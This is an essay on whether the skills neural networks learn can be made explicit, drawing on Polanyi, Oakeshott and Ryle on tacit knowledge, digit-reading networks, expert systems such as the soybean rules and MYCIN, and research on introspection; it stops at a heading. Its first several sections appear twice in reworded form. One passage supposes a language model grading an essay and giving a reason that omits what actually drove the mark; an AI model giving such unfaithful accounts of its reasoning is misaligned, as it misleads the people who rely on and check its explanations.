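# Can what neural networks learn be made explicit?

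## What it would mean to make a learned skill explicit

A neural network is a computer program that acquires a skill from examples. Programmers choose its general shape and collect the examples, and an automatic procedure does the rest. These networks translate, write software and read medical scans, but for the most part their makers cannot explain in detail how they do it. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to find out, mostly studies a network's behaviour or its inner workings. With language models, the networks that produce text, researchers can also ask the model. Either way, they hope to produce something a person can read, such as a set of rules, a procedure or a paragraph of plain words. Anyone who has to rely on such a system, repair it, or check what its training has disposed it to do would like more than a record of its past answers.

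People have the same trouble with their own skills, and philosophers were writing about it well before anyone could train a useful network.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote that we can know more than we can tell, and most later writers start from that phrase. His standard example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick out someone they know among a million strangers, but most cannot explain how they do it. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) groups this ability with swimming and cycling. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person does but that the person cannot fully state.

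Polanyi thought the cause lay in how attention works. When we recognise a friend, we attend to the friend and rely on the set of the eyes or the line of the jaw without attending to them. He called our awareness of the friend focal and our awareness of the features subsidiary. We could look directly at some subsidiary clues, such as objects at the edge of vision. Others, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, we cannot experience in themselves. Attending to the clues can also disrupt the performance. A pianist who concentrates on the movements of the fingers may find that they stop working.

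Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. By his account, the subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify which syllables those were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years before accepting it in 1960. If the result holds, people can learn a regularity and act on it without being able to report it.

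People can teach these skills without making them explicit. Medical students, for example, learn to read X-rays of the lung. According to Polanyi, the teacher supplies cases and corrections, and the student has to discover by effort what the teacher could not put into words. By the end of the course the student can read the X-rays too, but cannot explain how any better than the teacher can.

### The cook and the cookery book

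The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott drew a related distinction in his 1947 essay "Rationalism in Politics". He held that every activity involves both technical and practical knowledge. Technical knowledge, he wrote in a passage quoted in VoegelinView's *The Critique of Scientism*, "is susceptible of precise formulation" in rules, recipes or statements of fact. Practical knowledge "exists only in use". Someone can memorise every recipe in a cookery book and still lack an experienced chef's judgement. Falck explained in *Romanticism in Politics*, a review of Oakeshott's essays, that a correspondence course is enough to teach technique, but practical knowledge comes only from long contact with someone who practises the craft all the time.

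So far this is close to Polanyi, but Oakeshott added that rulebooks summarize skills people already have. In *Political Education*, his 1951 inaugural lecture at the London School of Economics, which King (1978) reprinted in *The Study of Politics*, he called a cookery book "nothing more than an abstract of somebody's knowledge of how to cook". He thought it was natural, but wrong, to imagine that an ignorant man could cook with just the book and some food. Someone could cook before anyone wrote the recipe, and a reader can use it only by already knowing roughly what to expect from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016), his general word for such a digest was "abridgment". He applied it to politics, his real subject, and read the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 as a short version of legal habits that the English had built up over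 centuries, although it looked like a fresh set of principles.

He thought abridgements could be useful. In the lecture he compared one to a caricature, which can bring out possibilities in a face that nobody had noticed. But he objected to people treating the abridgement as the whole of the knowledge and then correcting the practice to match it, because an abridgement tends to exaggerate one strand of the practice and drop others.

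The essay in VoegelinView fairly criticizes Oakeshott for never quite settling whether technical knowledge is a separate kind of knowledge or just a reduced version of practical knowledge, and for using examples, cooking and painting, that show every activity needs practical knowledge but not that it needs written rules. His contemporary Gilbert Ryle gives a better argument for the priority of practice. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then choosing the right rule, which can itself be done well or badly, would require consulting another rule, and so on without end. Since people do act intelligently, some of their competence must work without looking up a rule.

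Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, was less convinced by this than most philosophers who shared his outlook. By the 1980s, computer programs were making some medical diagnoses using rules that programmers had laboriously drawn from human experts, and a program applies its rules without mother-wit. He also doubted that we can learn much about a skill from someone's inability to describe it. Ryle had imagined a sailor boy who can tie complicated knots but cannot describe how. Nyíri replied that the boy might be bad at describing things in general, or that there might not yet be a good vocabulary for knots, and that with one he might describe them easily. For networks as well as people, it matters a good deal whether a skill is impossible to describe or only lacks a suitable vocabulary.

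### How a network learns

A small network that reads handwritten digits might take in each image as 784 numbers, one for the darkness of each dot in a 28 by 28 grid. These go to a middle layer of 100 units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by another number, called a weight, then adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Ten output units, one for each digit, take weighted sums of the 100 results in the same way, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Including the constants, the network has 79,510 adjustable numbers, and people usually call all of them weights.

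At the start the weights are random and so are the answers. Training consists of showing the network an image whose correct digit is already on file and computing a single number, the loss L, which is small when the right digit gets a high score and large when it does not. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w: how much the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The training program moves each weight a short step the other way,

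new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the length of the step. It does this again for the next image, or the next batch of images, and goes on for many passes through the collection. Gradually the outputs come to match the labels, including on images that were not in the collection. At no point does anyone write a rule such as "an 8 has two closed loops", and nobody decides what any particular weight should be.

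Language models learn by the same procedure but have far more weights, hundreds of billions or more. For them, the correct answer is the next word, or piece of a word, in an existing text. Developers then train them further to produce answers that people or automatic checks score highly.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. In the digit reader's middle layer, it is the 100 results for a given image. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something we can name. For example, some combination of the 100 numbers might be large when the image has a closed loop in its upper half and small otherwise. That combination would be an "upper loop" feature, and it might be spread over many units, with no unit devoted to it. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation, such as the weights that combine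 an upper-loop feature and a lower-loop feature into a high score for 8.

This network's knowledge is already entirely written down, in the sense that its 79,510 numbers are stored in a file and a second computer given a copy of them reads digits exactly as well as the first, without any apprenticeship or judgement of its own. In this respect the network differs greatly from Oakeshott's cook, whose complete skill we do not know how to read off from any record.

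It is not much use to a reader, though. A patient person with a pencil could do the arithmetic, and at one multiplication a second would need about 22 hours to classify a single digit. At the end that person would have the right answer and no better idea of what makes an 8 an 8. So the thing to look for is an explicit statement, meaning a description in rules, an algorithm or words that a person can read and use to predict or reproduce the skill. (How short such a statement can get before it has to leave something out is a mathematical question in its own right.)

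### Four tests for a statement

"Making a skill explicit" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about whether it is possible sometimes mean different ones.

One way to make a learned skill explicit is to find rules that predict the network's behaviour. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network. If someone writes a page of rules about loops and strokes, and the rules agree with the digit reader on 960 images out of 1,000, their fidelity on those images is 96 per cent. Fidelity measures agreement with the network, not with the correct answers, so good rules also reproduce the network's mistakes. It can also differ from one set of images to another. Rules that match the network well on neat adult handwriting may match it poorly on a child's.

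A more demanding aim is to find the algorithm the network runs. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, because different algorithms can produce the same answers. We can test a proposed algorithm by changing parts of the network's computation and checking whether the output changes as the proposal predicts. For example, if the network uses the upper-loop feature to tell an 8 from a 6, then erasing that feature from the activations while the network processes an 8 should push its answer towards 6. Erasing it while the network processes a 1 should have little effect.

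One can also ask a language model for a self-explanation, its own account in words of why it gave an output. Self-explanations are judged by their faithfulness, the degree to which they name what actually influenced the output. For example, a model might give an essay a low mark and say the reason is weak argument. If the mark rises when an experimenter changes only the name at the top of the page, the name influenced the mark and the explanation left it out. Sounding sensible is no evidence of faithfulness, because weak argument is a good reason for a low mark and the essay may in fact be weakly argued.

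The final test is whether a statement can teach the skill to a person or another machine that lacks it. Researchers can check this by giving the statement to learners, testing them on cases they have not seen, and comparing them with similar learners who did not get it.

### One skill under all four tests

Riding a bicycle shows how much a skill can differ from an explicit rule for it. According to physics, a rider who is tipping to one side should steer into a curve on that side. Polanyi gave the radius of the curve as r ~ v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. Turning produces a sideways effect of size v²/r, which has to offset a tipping effect from gravity of about gα when the angle is small (g is the acceleration due to gravity). At 5 metres a second and a tilt of about 6 degrees, the radius should be roughly 25 metres. At half that speed with the same tilt, it should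 be about 6 metres, which is why slow riders wobble.

The formula should predict a cyclist's behaviour fairly well. If we film a cyclist and measure speed and tilt, it will give a rough idea of how sharply the cyclist turns. But it does so because anything that stays upright on two wheels has to come close to following the formula, regardless of what goes on in the cyclist.

A modified bicycle has in effect tested whether riders use anything like the formula. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* recounts how friends of Destin, an expert cyclist, built him a bicycle with a gear that turns the front wheel the opposite way from the handlebars. The physics of balance is unchanged. If riders worked out the required curve and then turned the bars to produce it, knowing about the gear should have been nearly enough, since they would only need to swap left and right in the last step. But neither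 Destin nor anyone else who tried could ride it. He needed eight months of daily practice, after which he could no longer ride an ordinary bicycle, though that ability returned within 15 minutes. The demonstration had one main subject and no controls, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that riders follow a general rule whose last step they can change at will. Polanyi gave the similar example of people wearing spectacles that reverse left and right, who know exactly what correction to make but still go about helplessly for days.

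Polanyi pointed out that a cyclist can be completely wrong about how he keeps his balance and still ride well. A rider who sincerely explains that he balances only by shifting his weight, when he does it mostly by steering, is confabulating, which means giving a sincere-sounding explanation that is false. Another rider might say, "I turn towards the side I'm falling to." This explanation is more faithful because it names a real influence, but it gives no speeds or angles, so nobody could use it to predict the rider's path.

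The formula is useless as a lesson, at least for a child on a first bicycle. Polanyi and Nyíri agree on this but draw different conclusions from it. Polanyi took the case as evidence that explicit knowledge does nothing until someone has absorbed it tacitly. Nyíri thought that everything the cyclist knows could in principle be put into words; the mathematics describes it, and the description happens not to help. He remembered learning to ride by constantly falling off and then sometimes not falling off. Nyíri seems to me to have the stronger case on the narrow point, because a statement can be correct and detailed and still be the wrong thing to give a beginner.

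## What it would mean to make a learned skill explicit

A neural network is a computer program that acquires a skill from examples. Programmers choose its general shape and collect the examples, and an automatic procedure does the rest. Neural networks can translate, write software and read medical scans, but their makers usually cannot explain in any detail how they do it. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to find out, mostly study a network's behaviour or its inner workings. With language models, the networks that produce text, they can also ask the model. Either way, they hope to produce something a person can read, such as a set of rules, a procedure or a paragraph of plain words. Anyone who has to rely on such a system, repair it, or check what its training has disposed it to do wants more than a record of its past answers.

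People have the same trouble with their own skills, and philosophers were writing about it well before anyone could train a useful network.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up the subject by saying that we can know more than we can tell. His standard example is recognizing a face, which *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) sets beside swimming and cycling. Most people can pick out someone they know among a million strangers but cannot explain how they do it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but cannot fully state.

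Polanyi thought the cause was the way attention works. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the friend and relies on clues, such as the set of the eyes or the line of the jaw, without attending to them. He called the awareness of the friend focal and the awareness of the clues subsidiary. A person could deliberately look at some subsidiary clues, such as objects at the edge of vision, but nobody can directly experience others, such as the contraction of the eye muscles. Attending to the clues can also wreck the performance. A pianist who concentrates on the movements of their fingers may find that the fingers stop working.

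Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. By his account, the subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but when questioned they could not identify those syllables. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years before accepting it in 1960. If the result holds, people can learn a regularity and act on it without being able to report it.

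Polanyi argued that people can teach these skills without making them explicit. When medical students learn to read X-rays of the lung, the teacher supplies cases, and the students have to discover by effort what the teacher could not put into words. By the end of the course they can read the X-rays too, but they can't explain how any better than the teacher can.

### The cook and the cookery book

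The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott drew a related distinction in his 1947 essay "Rationalism in Politics". He held that every activity involves two sorts of knowledge. Technical knowledge, in a passage quoted in VoegelinView's *The Critique of Scientism*, "is susceptible of precise formulation" in rules, recipes or statements of fact. Practical knowledge "exists only in use". Someone can memorise every recipe in a cookery book and still lack an experienced chef's judgement. *Romanticism in Politics*, Falck's review of Oakeshott's essays, explains that a correspondence course is enough to teach technique, while practical knowledge comes only from long contact with someone who practises the craft all the time.

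So far this is close to Polanyi, but Oakeshott added that rulebooks come from skills people already have. In *Political Education*, his 1951 inaugural lecture at the London School of Economics, which King (1978) reprinted in *The Study of Politics*, he called a cookery book "nothing more than an abstract of somebody's knowledge of how to cook". Someone could cook before anyone wrote the recipe, and a reader can use the recipe only by already knowing roughly what to expect from it. His general word for such a digest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016), was "abridgment". He applied the idea to politics, his real subject. He read the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which looked like a new set of principles, as a short version of legal habits that the English had built up over centuries.

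He thought abridgements had some value. In the lecture he compared one to a caricature, which can bring out possibilities in a face that nobody had noticed. But an abridgement tends to exaggerate one part of a practice and omit others, so he objected to people who mistake it for the whole of the knowledge and then correct the practice to match it.

The essay in VoegelinView fairly criticizes Oakeshott for never quite settling whether technical knowledge is a separate kind of knowledge or just a reduced version of practical knowledge. It also points out that his examples of cooking and painting show that every activity needs practical knowledge, but not that it needs technical knowledge. His contemporary Gilbert Ryle gives a better argument for the priority of practice. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then choosing the right rule, which can itself be done well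 or badly, would require consulting a further rule, and so on without end. Since people do act intelligently, some of their competence must not depend on consulting rules.

Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, had less faith in this argument than most philosophers of his persuasion. By the 1980s, computer programs were making some medical diagnoses using rules that programmers had laboriously drawn out of human experts, and a program applies its rules without any mother-wit. He also doubted that being unable to describe a skill reveals much about the skill. Ryle had imagined a sailor boy who can tie complicated knots but cannot describe how. Nyíri replied that the boy might be bad at describing things generally, or that he might describe the knots easily if someone worked out a good vocabulary for them. For both people and networks, it matters whether a skill cannot be described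 or nobody has yet found the right words.

### How a network learns

A small network that reads handwritten digits can serve as an example. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 dots, which the network receives as 784 numbers giving the darkness of each dot. These go to a middle layer of 100 units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by another number, called a weight, and adds up the products and a constant. It outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Ten output units, one for each digit, take weighted sums of the 100 results, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Counting the constants, the network has 79,510 adjustable numbers, and people usually call all of them weights.

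At the start the weights are random and so are the answers. Training consists of showing the network an image whose correct digit is already on file and computing a single number, the loss L, which is small when the right digit gets a high score and large when it does not. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The training program moves each weight a short step the other way,

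new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the length of the step. It does this again for the next image, or the next batch of images, and goes on for many passes through the collection. Gradually the outputs come to match the labels, including on images from outside the collection. At no point does anyone write a rule such as "an 8 has two closed loops", and nobody decides what any particular weight should be.

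Language models learn by the same procedure on a far larger scale, with hundreds of billions of weights or more. For them, the correct answer is the next word, or piece of a word, in an existing text. Developers then train them further to produce answers that people or automatic checks score highly.

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input, such as the 100 numbers the digit reader's middle layer computes for an image. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something we can name. For example, if some combination of the 100 numbers were large whenever the image had a closed loop in its upper half and small otherwise, that combination would be an "upper loop" feature. It might involve many units. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one computation, such as the weights that combine an upper-loop feature and a lower-loop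 feature into a high score for 8.

One large difference between this network and Oakeshott's cook is that the network's skill is stored in a file, whereas nobody has a complete record of the cook's. If someone copies the 79,510 numbers in that file to a second computer, it will read digits exactly as well as the first, without any apprenticeship or judgement. In that sense the weights are already a complete written record.

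The record is not much use to a reader, though. A patient person with a pencil could do the arithmetic, and at one multiplication a second would need about 22 hours to classify a single digit. At the end that person would have the network's answer and no better idea of what makes an 8 an 8. So the thing to look for is an explicit statement, meaning a description in rules, an algorithm or words that a person can read and use to predict or reproduce the skill. (How short such a statement can get before it has to leave something out is a mathematical question in its own right.)

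### Four tests for a statement

"Making a skill explicit" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about whether it is possible sometimes have different meanings in mind.

One way to make a learned skill explicit is to find rules that predict the network's behaviour. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network. If someone writes a page of rules about loops and strokes, and the rules agree with the digit reader on 960 images out of 1,000, their fidelity is 96 per cent. Because fidelity compares the rules with the network rather than with the correct answers, good rules copy the network's mistakes too. Fidelity also depends on the images used to measure it, so rules that do well on neat adult handwriting may agree with the network less often on a child's.

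A more demanding aim is to find the algorithm the network runs. Matching the network's outputs is not enough to identify it, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. We can test a proposed algorithm by changing parts of the network's computation and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, if the network uses the upper-loop feature to tell an 8 from a 6, then erasing that pattern from the activations should push its answer for an 8 towards 6 and barely affect its answer for a 1.

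One can also ask a language model for a self-explanation, its own account in words of why it gave an output. Self-explanations are judged by their faithfulness, the degree to which they name what actually influenced the output. Suppose a model gives an essay a low mark and cites weak argument as the reason. If the mark rises when an experimenter changes only the name at the top of the page, the name influenced the mark and the explanation left that out. Sounding sensible is no evidence of faithfulness, because weak argument is a good reason for a low mark and the essay's argument may in fact be weak.

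A statement passes the final test, teaching, if a person or another machine that lacks the skill can learn it from the statement. Researchers can check this by giving the statement to learners, testing them on cases they have not seen, and comparing them with similar learners who did not get it.

### One skill under all four tests

Riding a bicycle shows how different a skill can be from an explicit rule for it. The physical rule is that a rider who is tipping to one side should steer into a curve on that side. Polanyi gave the curve's radius as r ~ v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. Turning produces a sideways acceleration of v²/r, which has to offset a tipping effect from gravity of about gα when the angle is small (g is the acceleration due to gravity). At 5 metres a second and a tilt of about 6 degrees, the radius should be roughly 25 metres. At half that speed it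 should be about 6 metres, so a slow rider has to turn much more sharply to stay up.

The formula should predict a cyclist's behaviour fairly well. Given the cyclist's speed and tilt, measured from film, it will give a rough idea of how sharply the cyclist turns. But it works because anything that stays upright on two wheels has to come close to following it, whatever goes on inside the cyclist.

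A bicycle with reversed steering provides some evidence about whether riders use anything like the formula. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* recounts how friends of Destin, an expert cyclist, built him a bicycle with a gear that turns the front wheel the opposite way from the handlebars. The physics of balance is the same on this bicycle. If riders worked out the required curve and then turned the handlebars to produce it, knowing about the gear should have been nearly enough, since they would only need to swap left and right in the last step. At first Destin could not ride it, and neither could anyone else. He learned after eight months of daily practice, but then found that he could no longer ride an ordinary bicycle, though that ability returned within 15 minutes. The demonstration had one main subject and no controls, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that riders follow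 a general rule whose last step they can change at will. Polanyi described a similar case, in which people wearing spectacles that reverse left and right know exactly what correction to make but still go about helplessly for days.

Polanyi pointed out that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance and still cycle perfectly well. A rider who sincerely says he balances only by shifting his weight, when he does it mainly by steering, is confabulating, which means giving a sincere-sounding explanation that is false. Another rider might say, "I turn towards the side I'm falling to." This explanation is more faithful because it names a real influence, but it includes no speeds or angles, so nobody could use it to predict the rider's path with any precision.

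Polanyi and Nyíri agree that the formula is useless as a lesson, at least for a child on a first bicycle, but they draw different conclusions from this. Polanyi took the case as evidence that explicit knowledge does nothing until someone has absorbed it tacitly. Nyíri thought all of the cyclist's knowledge could in principle be articulated, because the mathematics describes it, even though the description happens not to help. He remembered learning to ride by constantly falling off and then sometimes not falling off. Nyíri is surely right on the narrow point that a description can be correct and detailed and still be the wrong thing to give a beginner.

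Advice may help a learner while describing almost nothing about the skill. Telling a child on a bicycle to "keep pedalling" is useful because, according to the formula, the same tilt calls for a gentler curve at a higher speed, so small movements of the handlebars are enough. But the instruction doesn't explain balance, and nobody could work out from it how a rider steers.

The outcome of the teaching test also depends on the pupil. An engineer could build the formula into a robot with a tilt sensor and a steering motor, and the robot might be able to ride using the same formula that does nothing for the child. Oakeshott's cookery book likewise works for one reader and fails for another. Even a successful lesson doesn't show how much of the skill came from the text and how much from practice. Polanyi described a learner who has never seen a car, memorises a driving manual, and then tries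 to follow it at the wheel. Over time the text moves to the back of the driver's mind and the skill takes its place. To find out how much the manual contributed, one would have to give a second learner the same hours at the wheel without it.

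## What happens when human experts try to state their skill

The medical programs that impressed Nyíri were expert systems, which give advice by applying if-then rules. Getting the rules out of an expert could take months of interviews, and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called this step the bottleneck of applied artificial intelligence. Experts often struggled to supply the rules, and a few groups measured how much their rules left out.

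### The soybean rules

Michalski and Chilausky (1980, reprinted 1999), in *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples*, compared two ways of getting rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. In the first, plant pathologists described how they made a diagnosis and the researchers wrote the descriptions as rules. In the second, called rule induction, a program worked out rules to fit several hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. Both sets of rules relied on things a grower could observe in the field, such as the month, the rainfall and the spots on the leaves.

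Donald Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, gave the figures that people usually quote. The pathologist Barry Jacobsen's rules got 83 per cent of 376 new cases right. Jacobsen worked hard to improve them and reached 93 per cent. The induced rules got only one case wrong, and Jacobsen adopted them as reference material in place of his own.

The Illinois team's own figures from 1983 also favour the induced rules. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues tested both sets of rules on 340 cases. The program's first diagnosis was correct in 71.8 per cent of cases with the pathologists' rules and 97.6 per cent with the induced ones. But the program could also list alternatives, and it gave between two and three diagnoses per case on average. If a correct diagnosis anywhere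 on the list counts, the scores are 96.9 and 100 per cent. So the pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease but quite often failed to put it first.

The correct answers were pathologists' diagnoses, so the test measured how well each set of rules reproduced expert judgement. It shows that the experts' decisions followed regularities that their stated rules missed, but it is weaker evidence that they could never have stated those regularities. Some of the loss may have happened when the researchers had to translate ordinary descriptions into arithmetic. They assumed that 80 per cent of the weight should go to the symptoms an expert called significant and 20 per cent to the merely confirmatory ones. Jacobsen also gained ten points once he could see how his rules performed.

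*Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) describes an attempt by Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham to recheck the numbers. The public copy of the data listed 144 plants as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Edwards could not reproduce the published results even for a simple rule. For one leaf disease, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall and the induced rule required normal or low rainfall, and Edwards could not establish which was right. Correcting the contradictions in the data barely changed Edwards's own results, so the direction of the finding is probably right, but the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

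### Michie's conclusion

Michie concluded that the more complex a skill is, the larger the share of it that the person who has it cannot put into words. He called his Edinburgh laboratory's tests of this conclusive but gave no figures for them. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a later report to the US Army, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe sending thirteen chess grandmasters a long solution to a difficult endgame and asking them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the difficulty had awed the others, but grandmasters may ignore such a request for many other reasons.

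Michie proposed skipping most of the interview with the expert. Experts train apprentices mainly with a well-chosen series of examples, so a program might learn from the same examples and then display its rules on a screen. He used "superarticulacy" for the idea that such a program can explain a skill better than the person it learned from, and put the word in the title of a 1986 Royal Society lecture, *The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture*. He still held this view much later, claiming in *Discovery as Collaboration* that a program taught this way could acquire a more complete theory of a chess endgame than any unaided human had.

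Induced rules can also be unreadable, as Michie himself reported. Ross Quinlan used induction to determine whether the knight's side was about to lose in a chess endgame with king and rook against king and knight. From 715 example positions and 49 properties that Quinlan had worked out by hand, the program took 34 seconds to build a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. The tree was as accurate as the best program Quinlan could write in months of work, and ran five times faster. A chess master could make no sense of any part of it. Although every step was written down, the tree was no more an explicit statement than a digit reader's weights are. Michie recommended breaking a large problem into small ones and inducing a short rule for each.

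### Who chose the examples?

Brian Bloomfield of the Open University argued in *Capturing expertise by rule induction* that induction only moved the difficulty, because an expert still has to choose the examples and the attributes (the properties the program uses to describe each case). Experts who cannot say what their skill consists of may be no better at choosing examples that capture it. An attribute might also separate the examples by accident. If every patient in a small sample has a different age, age alone will sort them perfectly but be useless for the next patient.

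He tried a commercial induction program, Expert-Ease, on points in a plane, each labelled by whether it lay on the line y = x. A person would see the rule at once. The program could only use the values of x and y separately, so it divided the plane into blocks, some marked yes and some marked no. With more points it would have made smaller blocks, but it would never have arrived at "x equals y".

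Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, answered that experts' ability to supply good examples was a regular empirical finding, and cited the soybean figures. Newer programs could also detect irrelevant attributes, provided there were enough examples. As for the line, someone only had to supply "x equals y" as an attribute, and no rule, induced or handwritten, can do better than the vocabulary available to it. (Michie was a director of the company that supplied Expert-Ease, as the article disclosed.)

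The answer about accuracy is a good one, because a rule that works on hundreds of new cases deserves some trust wherever its examples came from. But accepting the answer about vocabulary means accepting most of Bloomfield's point. Michie had already written that only specialists could say which measurements were worth taking, and that they could do so easily. On that account, the soybean pathologists did state a good part of their skill when they said what to look at. They did much worse at stating how to combine those observations. In *More comments on rule induction*, Bloomfield added that an interviewer can press an expert to justify each rule and so record causes, which a list of examples does not contain.

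### Rules without reasons

Interviewers often did not record the causes either. MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infectious diseases, used rules that physicians had helped to write, and it did well in several formal evaluations. William Clancey and colleagues then built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) explains why the tutoring went badly.

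His main example is a rule about meningitis. If the infection is bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (with a strength of 0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1). A student will ask why steroids matter. They weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN had no record of this because it could reach a diagnosis without it. When a user typed "WHY", the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. If the user typed "WHY" again, it printed the rule that depended on that one.

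The physicians had deliberately ordered the conditions in each rule so that MYCIN would establish that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, but the program didn't record why. It also didn't record which causes the physicians thought of as common or unusual, or their general strategy of looking for facts that would widen the list of possible causes. In other places the order was arbitrary. MYCIN considered one kind of meningitis before another because one rule had a lower number, and a student who copied this would have learned an order with no medical meaning.

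Clancey also noted that an expert who knows the reason for a rule can tell when to break it, while a student who has only the rule cannot. This is analysis by one of the builders, and no trial compared students taught with and without the reasons, so it doesn't show how much the extra knowledge would have helped. It also doesn't show that the knowledge was tacit, since Clancey stated the reason for the steroids rule in a single sentence, and the physicians presumably could have too if the format had included a place for it.

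### Are the reasons people give the real ones?

The reason an expert gives for a judgement may not be what produced it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments in which people gave reasons that had not produced their choices. In one, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another, students memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Studying a pair such as "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to name Tide, but they tended to explain that Tide was well known or that their mothers used it.

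Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by consulting a shared theory of what would plausibly cause a choice. As evidence, they asked people who had not been through the experiment to guess what had influenced the participants, and the guesses closely resembled the participants' own reports. Even accurate reports were not evidence that participants had special access to their own minds if a stranger could have been equally accurate.

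Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the test was unfair. Each person in these experiments usually saw only one condition, so to report an influence correctly they would have had to know how people in the other condition behaved. A simpler objection to the stocking experiment is that shoppers who inspected the pairs from left to right may have liked the last one they handled, in which case "position" is not quite the right answer either. The experiments show that people can be sincere, fluent and wrong about why they chose something, but not how often this happens, because the researchers picked situations in which they expected it.

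In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Many gave reasons that fitted the wrong face, such as earrings or a hair colour that their real choice did not have. The same group found this effect, called choice blindness, again in shoppers who tasted jam and tea.

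How people are questioned greatly affects whether they notice the swap. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but had an interviewer help some participants carefully recall how they had made their choice before asking for their reasons. Those participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps, against 33 per cent for the others. The long interview may also have drawn attention to the choice, so some of the gain may come from better memory for the face rather than better knowledge of the reasons. In either version, the trick shows that people can convincingly explain a choice they never made, but it does not show that their explanations of real choices are invented.

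In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can reliably report what they are attending to, either at the time or shortly afterwards. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 while thinking aloud, for example, can name the intermediate products. People cannot report a process that never passes through attention, and if asked about it they will probably infer an answer. The theory accounts for the shoppers' answers, and it also predicts that experts will become less able to report a skill as practice makes its steps automatic.

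They also distinguished thinking aloud from explaining, because explaining can change how a person does the task. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this by pooling 94 comparisons involving about 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, but asking people to describe or explain their thinking did change it, usually for the better. This is good evidence that thinking aloud does little to change performance, but the resulting report can still omit most of what the person did.

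### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

Arthur Reber's experiments with artificial grammars tested skill that people struggle to explain, in a setting where the experimenter knows exactly what there is to learn. In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), students memorised strings of letters such as P, S, T, V and X, without being told that hidden rules determined which letter could follow which. Reber then told them that rules existed and asked them to sort new strings into those that obeyed the rules and those that did not. They were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but could say little about how they did it.

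Reber took this as evidence that people had absorbed the abstract structure unconsciously, but others disputed it. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) asked people to mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or not, and found that the marked parts were enough to account for their accuracy. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) showed some people only pairs of letters from the grammar, and they did nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. Perhaps, then, people had picked up many small facts, such as "V often follows T", and could report them when asked in the right way. Researchers agree that people can learn to sort the strings, but not on whether they learn anything that patient enough questioning could not bring out.

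Mathews and colleagues (1989) ran something close to the teaching test. People who were learning to sort the strings stopped at intervals to explain to an unseen partner how to do it, and the partners then tried to sort strings using only these instructions. The partners did better than chance, but worse than the people who had instructed them. The explanations therefore contained some knowledge of the grammar, though not all of it. With better instructions or more time to absorb them, the partners might have caught up.

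### Sexing day-old chicks

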